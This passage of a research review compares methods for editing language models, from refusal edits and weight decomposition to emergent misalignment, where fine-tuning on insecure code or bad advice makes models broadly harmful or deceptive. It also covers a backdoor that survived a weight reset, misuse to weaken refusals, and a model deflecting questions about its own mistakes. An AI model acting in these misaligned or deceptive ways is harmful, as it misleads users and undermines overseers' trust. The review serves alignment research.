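The mask helped most in the crime category in Llama 3.1, where it cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.4% to 2.6% while only slightly reducing refusals of harmful ones. Adding the mask improved both measures in at least eight of the 30 combinations of model and category. In three, all in the smaller Llama models, it improved neither measure and worsened at least one. Most of the rest improved one measure and worsened the other, so the paper's conclusion that the masked edit dominates the unmasked one is too strong.

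Besides the mask, the two edits also differed in how they were trained. The unmasked version used LoRA for 25 passes through its data, while C-ΔΘ trained the selected weights directly for 8. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their results for the same model and category sometimes differed between experiments. For crime, the 3-billion-weight Llama model edited with C-ΔΘ refused 67.0% of harmful requests and 10.8% of harmless ones in the main comparison, but 81.2% and 1.4% in a later experiment. This gap is larger than most of the differences between the masked and unmasked edits.

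A better-controlled test used the same training settings and α but edited the channels with the lowest scores. In Llama 3.1, the refusal rate for harmful requests averaged 20 percentage points higher with the traced channels than with the lowest-scoring ones. The traced channels also led to more refusals of harmless requests in four of the five categories, so some of the gap may be due only to a weaker edit in the low-scoring channels, which a larger α could have strengthened.

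In Gemma 3 (4B), the choice of channels mattered much less. The model refused an average of 69.0% of harmful prompts with the traced channels and 65.4% with the lowest-scoring ones. For health advice, however, it refused 26.4% of harmless prompts with the lowest-scoring channels, compared with 9.6% with the traced ones.

An edit to all of this Gemma model's linear layers also did well when α was 1. For sexual content, the edited model refused 83.0% of harmful prompts and 3.6% of harmless ones, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% with C-ΔΘ. In their main comparison, Kasliwal and colleagues chose α = 1.5 for this edit, and harmless refusals jumped to 32.2%. They argue that this jump makes the edit hard to tune, but they tested no values between 1 and 1.5.

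### Side effects and the problem of removal

C-ΔΘ did little damage to the models' general abilities. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within 1.5 points of the original in Llama 3.1 and the smaller Gemma 3 model, and mathematics scores fell by at most 2.5 points. Instruction following fell the most, with the sexual-content edit lowering Llama 3.1's score from 73.9% to 65.4%.

Edits aimed at one kind of harm also affected refusals of other kinds. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, the crime edit raised Llama 3.1's refusals of sexual requests from 67.5% to 97.5% and of legal requests from 65% to 100%. This is consistent with the large overlap between the masks. The harmless test prompts were general instructions, such as a request for adjectives to describe a day, and were easy to tell apart from harmful ones. They would not show whether the model had started to refuse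 harmless questions about crime, such as a novelist's questions about burglary.

C-ΔΘ adds a behaviour, which is probably easier than removing one. To make a model refuse, an edit needs to create only one sufficiently strong route to refusal, whereas removing a behaviour means dealing with every route that can produce it. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their tracing may miss redundant routes. Khilar ran into this problem with a backdoor that survived a reset of all the examined weights.

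Kasliwal and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the same weight difference to weaken refusals, and they plan to restrict access to it. They report no experiment on removing refusals, and they don't report whether brief retraining undoes the added ones. They also leave open whether the method would work for behaviours with less obvious wording, such as sycophancy.

### Splitting weights into components

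C-ΔΘ selects whole channels, but a single channel can take part in many unrelated computations. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into parts that each do a separate job. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component reads the part of the input along its direction v and writes along its direction u. SVD has the same form, but its directions are always at right angles and there are never more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions, so the weights alone no longer determine the answer. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) can be split in either of these ways:

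| Split | First component | Second component | Matrix after deleting the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 0) |

Both splits add up to the same matrix, but the effect of deleting a component depends on which split it comes from. To choose between such splits, Bushnaq and colleagues look at how the model uses its weights on real text. They train the components so that the model needs as few as possible for any one input, and so that deleting any combination of the others barely changes its output. During training, they use an algorithm to search for the combinations of deletions that change the output most, and they adjust the components to reduce that change.

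Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, and found about 10,000 active components, many with recognisable roles. In one test, they deleted two MLP components involved in closing angle brackets, and the probability of the correct bracket fell from 54.7% to 4.6%. Deleting just one lowered it only to 15.8% or 24.3%, depending on which they deleted, which shows how one component can partly compensate for the loss of another.

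The components were not fully separate. A short search for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded components found only ones with a limited effect on the model's output, but a longer search found combinations that changed it drastically. Editing several components together could therefore have side effects that testing them one at a time would miss.

### Editing one component by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also used a component to change how the model completes emoticons. They wanted the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face by writing "o" after an opening such as ":". The edit could not make "o" follow every colon, because colons have many other uses.

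They found six components in the third layer's final MLP matrix that were active mainly at the start of emoticons, and chose one of them. They kept its reading direction v, which determined when it was active, and replaced its writing direction u:

W' = W − (u + αd)vᵀ

Here d is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength. The term −uvᵀ deletes the old component and −αdvᵀ adds the new one. The new term has a minus sign because the input's dot product with v is negative at the start of an emoticon, so the two negatives cancel.

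The edit made "o" more likely where the component was active. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on other text throughout the dataset. They made the same comparison for LoRA adapters trained to predict "o" while leaving nearby predictions unchanged.

Adapters trained on 947 examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit on both measures. Adapters trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit near the emoticons but worse on other text. The adapters also relied on the decomposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues chose the training examples using the component's activity. In this experiment, the component was at least as useful for finding examples of the behaviour as for editing it.

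Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task with a few components that seemed to do nothing else. They think hand edits are more promising when labelled training data is scarce or when people need to understand exactly what an edit does. As with C-ΔΘ, the experiment mainly added a response. It left the other five emoticon components in place.

### How far component edits spread

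In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested component edits in larger models. They argue that activations can help determine how best to split the weights into components, and propose a method, ASPD, that pairs each component with a feature in the model's activations. A feature here is a direction that becomes active for a recognisable kind of text, such as names or news organisations.

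To measure how far edits spread, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a matrix's output into thousands of features. They chose a target feature, deleted the matrix components with the largest estimated effect on it, and ran the edited matrix on a million tokens. Their localisation score is the share of the total change in feature activity that falls on the target. They also divided this score by the score for deleting the same number of randomly chosen components.

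The table shows results for single target features in one matrix from each model. VPD is Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The transcoder is a related network that approximates the matrix's output, and Cao and colleagues treat its parts as weight components.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 times random (4.0% on target) | 2.7 times (1.3%) | 6.7 times (5.3%) |
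| Transcoder | 3.0 times (4.9%) | 4.3 times (1.2%) | 2.5 times (5.0%) |
| VPD | 0.9 times (1.7%) | 0.5 times (0.4%) | 0.9 times (2.0%) |

In edits to Qwen3 that included sets of up to 50 target features, ASPD's edits were 11.1 times as localised as random deletion, while VPD's were 0.8 times as localised. VPD's components were therefore no better than random choices in the larger models. This may be partly because Cao and colleagues used VPD to decompose single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had used it to decompose a whole small model.

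The ratios make ASPD look more precise than it is. Even in Qwen3, about 95% of the measured change fell on features other than the target. The share that fell on the target was almost the same for the transcoder, so ASPD's higher ratio in Qwen3 mostly reflects a lower score for its random deletions. The 95% may include features closely related to the target, and small changes spread over thousands of features may not affect what the model writes. Cao and colleagues did not measure how these edits affected the model's answers.

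### Why tracing might help here but not with facts

The results for C-ΔΘ seem to conflict with those of Hase and colleagues, who found that causal tracing barely helped to predict where to edit a fact. One reason may be that the studies measured different things. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed its target, and edits to many different layers often could. The clearest benefit of C-ΔΘ's mask was fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Choosing where to edit can therefore limit side effects even when edits elsewhere would also change the behaviour.

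The tracing methods also differ. Causal tracing tests which activations can restore a fact, whereas C-ΔΘ compares a refusal with an agreement, the same two responses that the fine-tuning then separates. C-ΔΘ also averages over hundreds of prompts and selects individual channels instead of layers.

But C-ΔΘ has not been compared with a single mask used for every category, or with an edit to the early and final layers without any tracing, which is the kind of test causal tracing failed. Since C-ΔΘ's masks overlap so much, a single mask might work nearly as well.

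Traced locations can also become outdated during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered for different tasks while they fine-tuned a Mistral and a Llama model. The important attention components shifted considerably, even for tasks the models already did well, while the MLP components were more stable. They argue that methods that locate components before changing them appear to work mainly because researchers test them on factual knowledge, which depends heavily on MLPs. C-ΔΘ edits only MLP weights, so it may benefit from the same stability. That stability cannot fully explain its results, though, because causal tracing also identified MLPs.

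The most favourable evidence for removal comes from models in which researchers knew in advance which weights to edit. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

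Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but they mostly missed the weights that stored them, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the correct location, even a simple gradient-based method removed the details in a way that resisted these attacks. This shows what perfect localisation could achieve, but it doesn't show what tracing can currently achieve, because ordinary training doesn't confine information to a known set of weights.

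The weights that store a piece of information may not be the best ones to edit. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers accurately located information they had inserted, but the location did not predict which edit would work better. The best weights to edit depended on the training objective and the kind of data.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found no clear advantage for four localisation methods over untargeted edits in removing knowledge. One method, which used features to choose the weights, made the knowledge harder to recover than a comparison method did, but so did several edits based on random features. Because the random controls were incomplete, the experiment could not separate the effect of choosing the right features from the effect of the edit itself.

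Emergent misalignment would be harder to trace than refusal. C-ΔΘ scores channels at a single token, just after the words that begin a refusal or an agreement. A misaligned answer can begin with the same words as a harmless one and turn harmful several sentences later, so researchers would need to compare whole answers.

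## The activation direction behind emergent misalignment

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared whole answers by averaging a model's activations over all the tokens in each one. They found an activation direction that can both cause and reduce emergent misalignment. Later studies found related directions in models before any harmful fine-tuning, and prevented misalignment by blocking them during training. But directions from different fine-tunes may overlap only partly, and removing one after training leaves much of the misalignment in place.

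### How far misaligned models share a direction

Soligo and colleagues found their direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding it to the activations of the original chat model made the model misaligned. Projecting it out of a misaligned model made misaligned answers much less common. A direction taken from one fine-tuned model also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data and with larger LoRA adapters, so the models seemed to have changed internally in similar ways.

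Nadaf found similar convergence in three published model organisms based on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. They were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. An index of how far their activations had shifted in the same direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found less agreement. They extracted directions from versions of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on the same three kinds of advice or on insecure code. Before comparing the directions, they whitened the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Without this step, two directions can look similar just because activations vary most along one axis. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of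 0.98. If activations vary ten times as much along the first axis as the second, whitening turns these directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

Whitening lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The most similar pair was code and medicine, at 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had similarities between 0.75 and 0.84, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the low similarity between datasets. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that each dataset uses a largely separate direction with a small shared component.

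Their removal test supports the same conclusion. Projecting a medical model's own direction out of its activations lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but projecting out the code direction did not lower it. This conflicts with the transfer that Soligo and colleagues reported. The fine-tuning method may explain the conflict better than the difference between code and medicine, because the code and medical directions were the most similar pair. Soligo and colleagues transferred directions between LoRA fine-tunes, while Drake and Eberstadt took the code direction from a LoRA model and tested it in a fully fine-tuned one.

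### Narrow and general solutions

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why this rarely happens in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They managed to train a narrowly misaligned model by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other subjects

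The KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ, and is zero when the predictions are identical. Here it compares the fine-tuned model with the original on subjects other than medicine, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. A narrow solution therefore exists, and Soligo and colleagues found that it has its own activation direction.

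Without the penalty, training arrived at the general solution. This solution had a lower loss on the training data, and random disturbances raised its loss less. Training moves towards lower loss in small, noisy steps, so both properties make the general solution easier to reach and keep.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the first advantage by measuring how the loss changes when they push the original chat model's activations slightly towards misalignment. On insecure code, the slope of the loss was −0.52, so the push made the training answers easier to predict. A push in a random direction gave a slope of about zero, while the push towards misalignment gave −0.37 on secure code. Much of the advantage therefore applies to code in general, and a smaller part is specific to insecure code.

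Nadaf found a similar mixture in the first step of training. On unrelated questions, a first step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones by more than a first step on the educational version of the same code did. This was true for 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. A first step on harmless conversation pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code did. The apparent intent behind the data has a measurable effect from the start, but most of the early shift has some other cause, which Nadaf could not identify.

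### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Soligo and colleagues needed a misaligned model to find their direction. Nadaf instead looked for one in the original Qwen2.5 chat model, in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer to a question, with a system prompt that does not describe the speaker.
2. The model reads this answer twice. The first time, the system prompt describes a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance. The second time, it describes a writer who gives cautious and helpful guidance.
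3. Subtracting the average activations of the second reading from those of the first gives one difference for each layer. The answer is identical in both readings, so the difference reflects what the prompt said about the writer and not the content of the answer.
4. Twelve questions and 24 layers give 288 differences for each subject. SVD reduces them to the four main directions.

Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, which gave four subspaces. Their average overlap was 0.513, on the same measure that Ponkshe and colleagues used for weight updates. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.0008.

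Nadaf found even more overlap between subjects, 0.801, when the subspaces came from contrasts in writing style, such as formal and casual, so high overlap alone does not make these directions special. Nadaf then checked whether the "persona directions", as the paper calls them, were mainly directions for style. About 82% of the combined persona subspace lay outside the combined style subspace, so the two were mostly distinct. Nadaf calculated these figures without whitening the activations, which may make the four subjects look more alike than they would in Drake and Eberstadt's comparison.

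The stronger evidence comes from adding the persona directions to the original model while it answered questions. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, compared with 27.7% for the fine-tuned model. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent, and a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment. The original chat model therefore already had the capacity to give such answers. Nadaf did not repeat the extraction on the base model, so it is unclear whether this capacity came from pre-training or later chat training.

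Drake and Eberstadt also caused misalignment without harmful fine-tuning, though usually less than such fine-tuning causes. They took a direction from a fine-tuned model and added it to another model that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

They then built a second direction in the original chat model, again without using any misaligned model. Adding it to the chat model raised misalignment to 11.5%, whereas adding the direction from the insecure-code model at the same strength produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction roughly halved misalignment, but removing the one from the original chat model did not reduce it. A direction that can cause misalignment is therefore not necessarily the one that a misaligned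 model relies on, so researchers need to test both adding and removing it.

### Projection during and after training

Nadaf next tested whether misalignment could develop without the persona directions. Nadaf projected four directions out of the activations at three layers throughout LoRA fine-tuning on harmful advice. The next table compares this with projection after training and with similar experiments by Drake and Eberstadt. Each used random directions as a control.

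| Model size and training data | When projection took place | Fall in misaligned answers | Fall with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, harmful advice | During training | 100% | 1% |
| 32 billion weights, insecure code | During training | 66% | 7% |
| 14 billion weights, harmful advice | After training | 36% | None |
| 32 billion weights, bad medical advice | After training | 54% | None |

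In Nadaf's experiment, projection during training lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0% across 2,100 answers from three training runs, and coherence improved. The persona directions partly overlapped with a direction linked to the model's usual assistant behaviour, but removing that overlap first did not change the result.

The projection also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice in its training data. Its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000, far exceeding the maximum loss of 5 percentage points that Nadaf had set before the experiment. This score and the main result come from the same alignment ratings, so they are not fully independent. Still, a model that cannot represent a reckless adviser may be unable to learn reckless advice on any subject. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray a harmful character on request, or whether its general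 abilities had suffered.

Drake and Eberstadt's model kept most of its narrow skill of writing insecure code. After projection during training, 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% after projection with random directions. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the effect held in three training runs. A model can learn to write insecure code as a technical habit without treating the speaker as malicious, which may explain why the misalignment was easier to separate from the insecure code here. They also switched the projection off before testing, so the improvement came from what the model had learned, not from interference with its answers.

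Projection after training was less effective in both studies. In Nadaf's model it removed only about a third of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). This may be because the trained model has other ways to produce misaligned answers, or because projecting at three layers is too weak once training has finished. Nadaf's results do not distinguish between the two. Nadaf also tried using the same directions to edit the weights, but this did not remove the misalignment.

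### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Whether training uses the misalignment direction also depends on the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-weight chat model on the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning:

| Training data | Misaligned answers after LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

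The figures for insecure code combine four training runs. LoRA did not always cause misalignment. In one run, only 0.12% of answers were misaligned, the same as after training on secure code. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, at most 0.75% of answers were misaligned in any run, but the medical results show that full fine-tuning is not safe in general.

The results for activations were similar. LoRA training on insecure code shifted them towards the misalignment direction (cosine 0.11), whereas full fine-tuning shifted them away from it (cosine −0.10). The signs depended on the text used for the measurement. On answers to a separate set of questions, both methods shifted activations away from the misalignment direction, and full fine-tuning again shifted them further.

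The LoRA weight updates were also concentrated along this direction, at 3.7 times chance level, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. This is more encouraging for weight editing than Nadaf's finding of chance-level overlap. However, this direction was taken from models that were already misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt used the direction they had built in the original chat model, the figure was at most 1.5 times chance level for either method.

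Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference between the methods to capacity. Full fine-tuning can change enough weights to build a separate solution for insecure code, while a small adapter has to reuse something that already exists. Consistent with this, misalignment fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 7.4%, 5.1% and 1.3% with ranks 8, 32 and 64. But the larger adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so rank may not be the only cause. The pattern did not appear in versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion weights, where no adapter trained on insecure code produced much more than 2% misalignment.

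Capacity cannot explain why full fine-tuning on bad advice causes misalignment, so Drake and Eberstadt looked again at the training loss. They measured how steeply the loss changed along the misalignment direction after full fine-tuning, and compared this slope with a rating of how openly harmful each dataset was.

| Training data | How openly harmful (0–100) | Steepness of the loss | Misaligned answers |
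|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The datasets fall in the right order when ranked by the steepness of the loss, but not when ranked by how overt the harm is. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, moving along the direction hardly changes the loss, as expected if the model has a separate solution. With only four datasets and one training run per model, this pattern is promising but not yet a reliable test.

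### Why steering away can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent misalignment by steering activations away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but this made it worse. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the model with 7 billion weights and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the model with 32 billion. The increase occurred in all three training runs at each size. Steering along random directions left misalignment at or below its usual level.

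Steering and projection both push against the direction, but they do so in different ways. For a direction d of length one and an activation h, the two operations are

projection: h' = h − d(dᵀh)

steering away: h' = h − αd

dᵀh is the activation's coordinate along d. Projection sets this coordinate to zero whatever its original value, while steering subtracts a fixed amount α. Training can therefore cancel the effect of steering by raising the coordinate by α, but it can't cancel the effect of projection by changing the coordinate.

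Suppose that the coordinate starts at 1, and that the model fits its training data best when later layers receive a value of 3. If training can change only this coordinate, the operations have the following effects:

| Operation during training | Value that later layers receive at first | Change made by training | Coordinate once the operation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Steer away by 4 | −3 | +6 | 7 |
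| Steer towards by 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Steering away from misalignment during training leaves the model with a higher coordinate along d than ordinary training does. Steering towards misalignment removes the need for training to change the coordinate, so the coordinate returns to its original value when steering stops. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this second method, called preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Projection does not guarantee success, because real training can also change other directions, and layers after the projection can add a component along d again.

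A penalty on the unwanted direction leaves the model more room to compensate than projection does. Nadaf cites two published penalties that failed. Under one, the model learned to represent the unwanted trait along other directions. Under the other, misalignment came back during a second pass through the data. In Nadaf's experiments, the effect of projection lasted through a second pass.

Nadaf attributes the backfiring to steering itself, whereas Drake and Eberstadt attribute it mainly to the training data. They argue that the direction is a shortcut the model can do without when it is trained on insecure code, but part of the solution it learns when it is trained on bad medical advice. Their projection and steering experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because they used projection with LoRA on insecure code and steering with full fine-tuning on medical advice. Nadaf's success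 with projection on harmful advice suggests that the operation matters, but that experiment used LoRA and a different model size. A fairer test would apply both operations to the same model, with the same data and fine-tuning method.

Changing the training prompts prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the code as part of a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested, misalignment after LoRA training fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the activations stopped shifting towards misalignment. With this method, called inoculation, the model also learned less of the narrow behaviour. The share of its code that was insecure fell from 28% to 10%, a drop that projection largely avoided.

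### Inducing and reversing misalignment

Adding a direction has generally had a stronger effect than removing it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied this in small GPT-2 models they trained from scratch on an artificial language. Every prompt had two valid answers. They first trained a model to choose the "aligned" answer on all 30 combinations of task and subject, then gave it ten training steps on the "misaligned" answer for just one combination. The model then began choosing the misaligned answer for other combinations too, especially those with similar tasks.

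Askin and colleagues compared the activations of the aligned and misaligned models on 500 examples and used SVD to find the main direction of difference. Adding this direction to the aligned model at five times its natural strength cut aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting it from the misaligned model raised them only from 55% to 64%, recovering less than a quarter of the 41 percentage points lost to misalignment. The gap between the two effects was smaller in a larger artificial language, where addition lowered aligned answers from 76% to 54% and subtraction raised them from 38% to 44%.

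Askin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves the model to a region of lower loss and that a single direction reverses only part of the move. As with refusals, it is probably also easier to create one strong route to a behaviour than to remove every existing route.

Askin and colleagues found, however, that retraining Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on aligned answers usually brought misalignment down to a low level, even if the new answers covered a different task or subject. Unlike steering along one direction, retraining can change many directions at once.

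### Different kinds of misalignment

All these experiments count misaligned answers without separating different kinds. The exception is EMERGE, the eight-behaviour benchmark that Domingues and colleagues published in November 2026. If a behaviour appears at rate r before fine-tuning and r' afterwards, its EMERGE score is

(r' − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, scores 0.5, because it is half of the possible increase. This puts common behaviours such as deception on the same scale as rare ones. The benchmark leaves out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code does not count as broadly misaligned just for writing malware.

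Across 104 fine-tuned models, the average score correlated with the misalignment rate on the eight questions that most researchers use (0.84). The standard rate is therefore a good guide to how much a model has changed overall. However, in 68% of the 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The largest differences were usually in deception. Models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions but a discrimination score of 0.18.

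This could affect what a misalignment direction captures. Drake and Eberstadt estimated all four of their main directions from answers to the same eight questions. If those questions rarely bring out deception or discrimination, removing one of these directions could lower the standard misalignment rate but leave those behaviours unchanged. They also tested one direction on 20 other questions. Adding it to the base model produced 6.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% for a random direction, so its effect extended beyond the original eight questions. But they did not score different kinds of misalignment separately.

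Askin and colleagues found another limit on how general the misalignment is. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one task, such as giving advice or summarising a text, in medicine, finance or sport. The misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary of a medical text.

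Researchers can also build a direction for a single trait. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did this for honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using 50 scenarios in which a user asked a model about a mistake it had made. The system prompt had two versions, which differed only in a final instruction to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect the question. They trained a classifier to tell the resulting activations apart and used it to find the direction. They then steered only the tokens that the classifier placed on the dishonest side, which preserved the model's general abilities better than steering every token. The direction came from an aligned model, but steering with it also restored honesty in an emergently misaligned one.

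## Attempts to edit emergent misalignment out of the weights

Projecting the persona directions out of the activations during fine-tuning kept Nadaf's model from becoming misaligned, but a developer whose model is already misaligned would need to change the weights instead. Nadaf tested two restrictions on how training could change the weights and three edits to the weights after training, all in the 14-billion-weight chat version of Qwen2.5. None of the edits worked. One restriction lowered misalignment slightly but also made the model worse at portraying bad characters on request.

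### The misalignment margin

For most of these tests, Nadaf used a more sensitive measure than the share of misaligned answers. It compares how likely a model is to give two prepared answers to the same question, one misaligned and one aligned:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The margin is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a rise of one nat makes the misaligned answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the aligned one. The original chat model averaged −79.4 nats over 195 pairs of answers, so it strongly favoured the aligned ones. The three published misaligned models scored about 30 nats higher. The margin can change by too little to affect what a model writes, so a lower margin does not necessarily mean fewer misaligned answers.

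### Restricting weight changes during training

In a LoRA update BA, the columns of B determine what the update can write to the residual stream. Nadaf trained adapters on the two matrices in each layer that write to this stream. At every training step, a filter removed the persona directions from the gradient of B before the weights changed:

∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

The columns of U are 12 persona directions from three layers. With the filter, 26.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. The model also learned the harmful advice in its training data about equally well, scoring 0.819 with the filter and 0.801 without it.

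Nadaf then reversed the filter to keep only the persona directions. Misalignment fell to 11.5% and the score for the harmful advice fell to 0.507. An update largely confined to 12 of 5,120 possible directions could still cause some misalignment, but misalignment from ordinary training did not depend on those directions.

The second restriction used the same kind of filter with different directions, which Nadaf derived from the weight changes in the three published misaligned models rather than from activations. For each model, SVD gave the four main output directions of the update across layers 12 to 35. Another SVD reduced the resulting 12 directions to eight, which Nadaf calls the write core.

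Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data put 17.1% of the energy of B into the write core, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. The filter lowered this to 0.08%. The next table compares the resulting model with one trained without a filter and one trained with a filter for eight random directions.

| Directions blocked during training | Misalignment margin | Misaligned answers | Margin for portraying bad characters |
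|---|---|---|---|
| None | −34.61 | 22.6% | 9.31 |
| Write core | −35.15 | 20.9% | 3.50 |
| Random | −34.76 | Not scored | 9.56 |

Blocking the write core lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, 3.6 times as much as blocking random directions. This is much smaller than the 30 nats that separate the published misaligned models from the original. The statistical evidence is also borderline. Nadaf got a p-value of 0.033 when treating every pair of answers as independent, but 0.052 when grouping the pairs by question. Each row of the table comes from a single training run.

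The last column covers requests such as writing a villain's dialogue or explaining malware, and compares a capable answer in character with a refusal. Nadaf had decided in advance that the fall in misalignment should exceed the loss on this measure, but the loss was more than ten times the fall. Both margins count text by a bad author as the positive side, so a filter that made all such text less likely would lower both. A weaker filter might have reduced misalignment without this loss, but Nadaf tested only the full-strength version.

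It is also unclear how much of the write core is specific to misalignment. All three source models learned to give bad advice, so their updates may share changes that have more to do with giving advice than with being harmful. Damirchi and colleagues found that toxicity vectors similarly overlapped with the updates from unrelated fine-tunes. A write core built from harmless fine-tunes would be a useful comparison, but Nadaf did not build one.

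### Separating misalignment from acting

The three edits to finished weights all used directions that Nadaf found in activations. Nadaf treated each direction as an output direction of the weight matrices and projected it out. Nadaf evaluated the edits using only margins, not newly generated answers.

The first edit tested whether a general tendency towards misalignment can be separated from the ability to depict a bad character. Nadaf found directions for the tendency by comparing prompts that described the assistant as misaligned with prompts that described it as aligned, and directions for the ability by comparing requests to quote a villain with requests to quote a neutral character. After Nadaf projected the ability directions out of the tendency directions, about 99% of the tendency directions remained, so the two seemed almost entirely separate.

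Nadaf then projected the remaining direction out of six matrices in the original chat model, the two that write to the residual stream in each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats and the margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46, whereas a selective edit would have lowered the misalignment margin more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the edit may have affected both equally.

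The test could detect a selective effect, since removing the main villain direction lowered the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.80 nats and the misalignment margin by only 0.05. However, the 195 pairs of answers came from just 75 questions, and Nadaf acknowledges that the test could have missed a modest effect. As with the robot skills, nearly perpendicular directions did not guarantee a selective edit.

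### Subtracting the persona component

Only the second edit changed models that were already misaligned. For each of the three published models, Nadaf calculated the part of the weight difference that lay along the 12 persona directions and subtracted it:

ΔW' = ΔW − UUᵀΔW

| Harmful training data | Fall in misalignment margin | Fall in margin for the harmful training task |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.03 | 0.27 |
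| Financial advice | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Extreme sports | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 nats, so the subtraction reversed at most 0.5% of the rise. In two models, it weakened the task in the training data more than it weakened broad misalignment. Subtracting a random component of the same size also changed the misalignment margin in two models, so even these small falls may have little to do with the persona directions.

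The edit was weak because it removed only the persona component, which made up 0.3% of the weight difference, and left the other 99.7% in place. If this share refers to squared entries, 12 random directions would contain 0.23% on average, so the persona directions held only slightly more of the fine-tuning change than chance would predict.

### Testing for removal by inducing misalignment again

The third edit projected the persona directions out of the same six matrices as the first. Nadaf again edited the original chat model, so there was no existing misalignment to remove. The aim was to find out whether the edit made misalignment harder to induce, using a three-step test:

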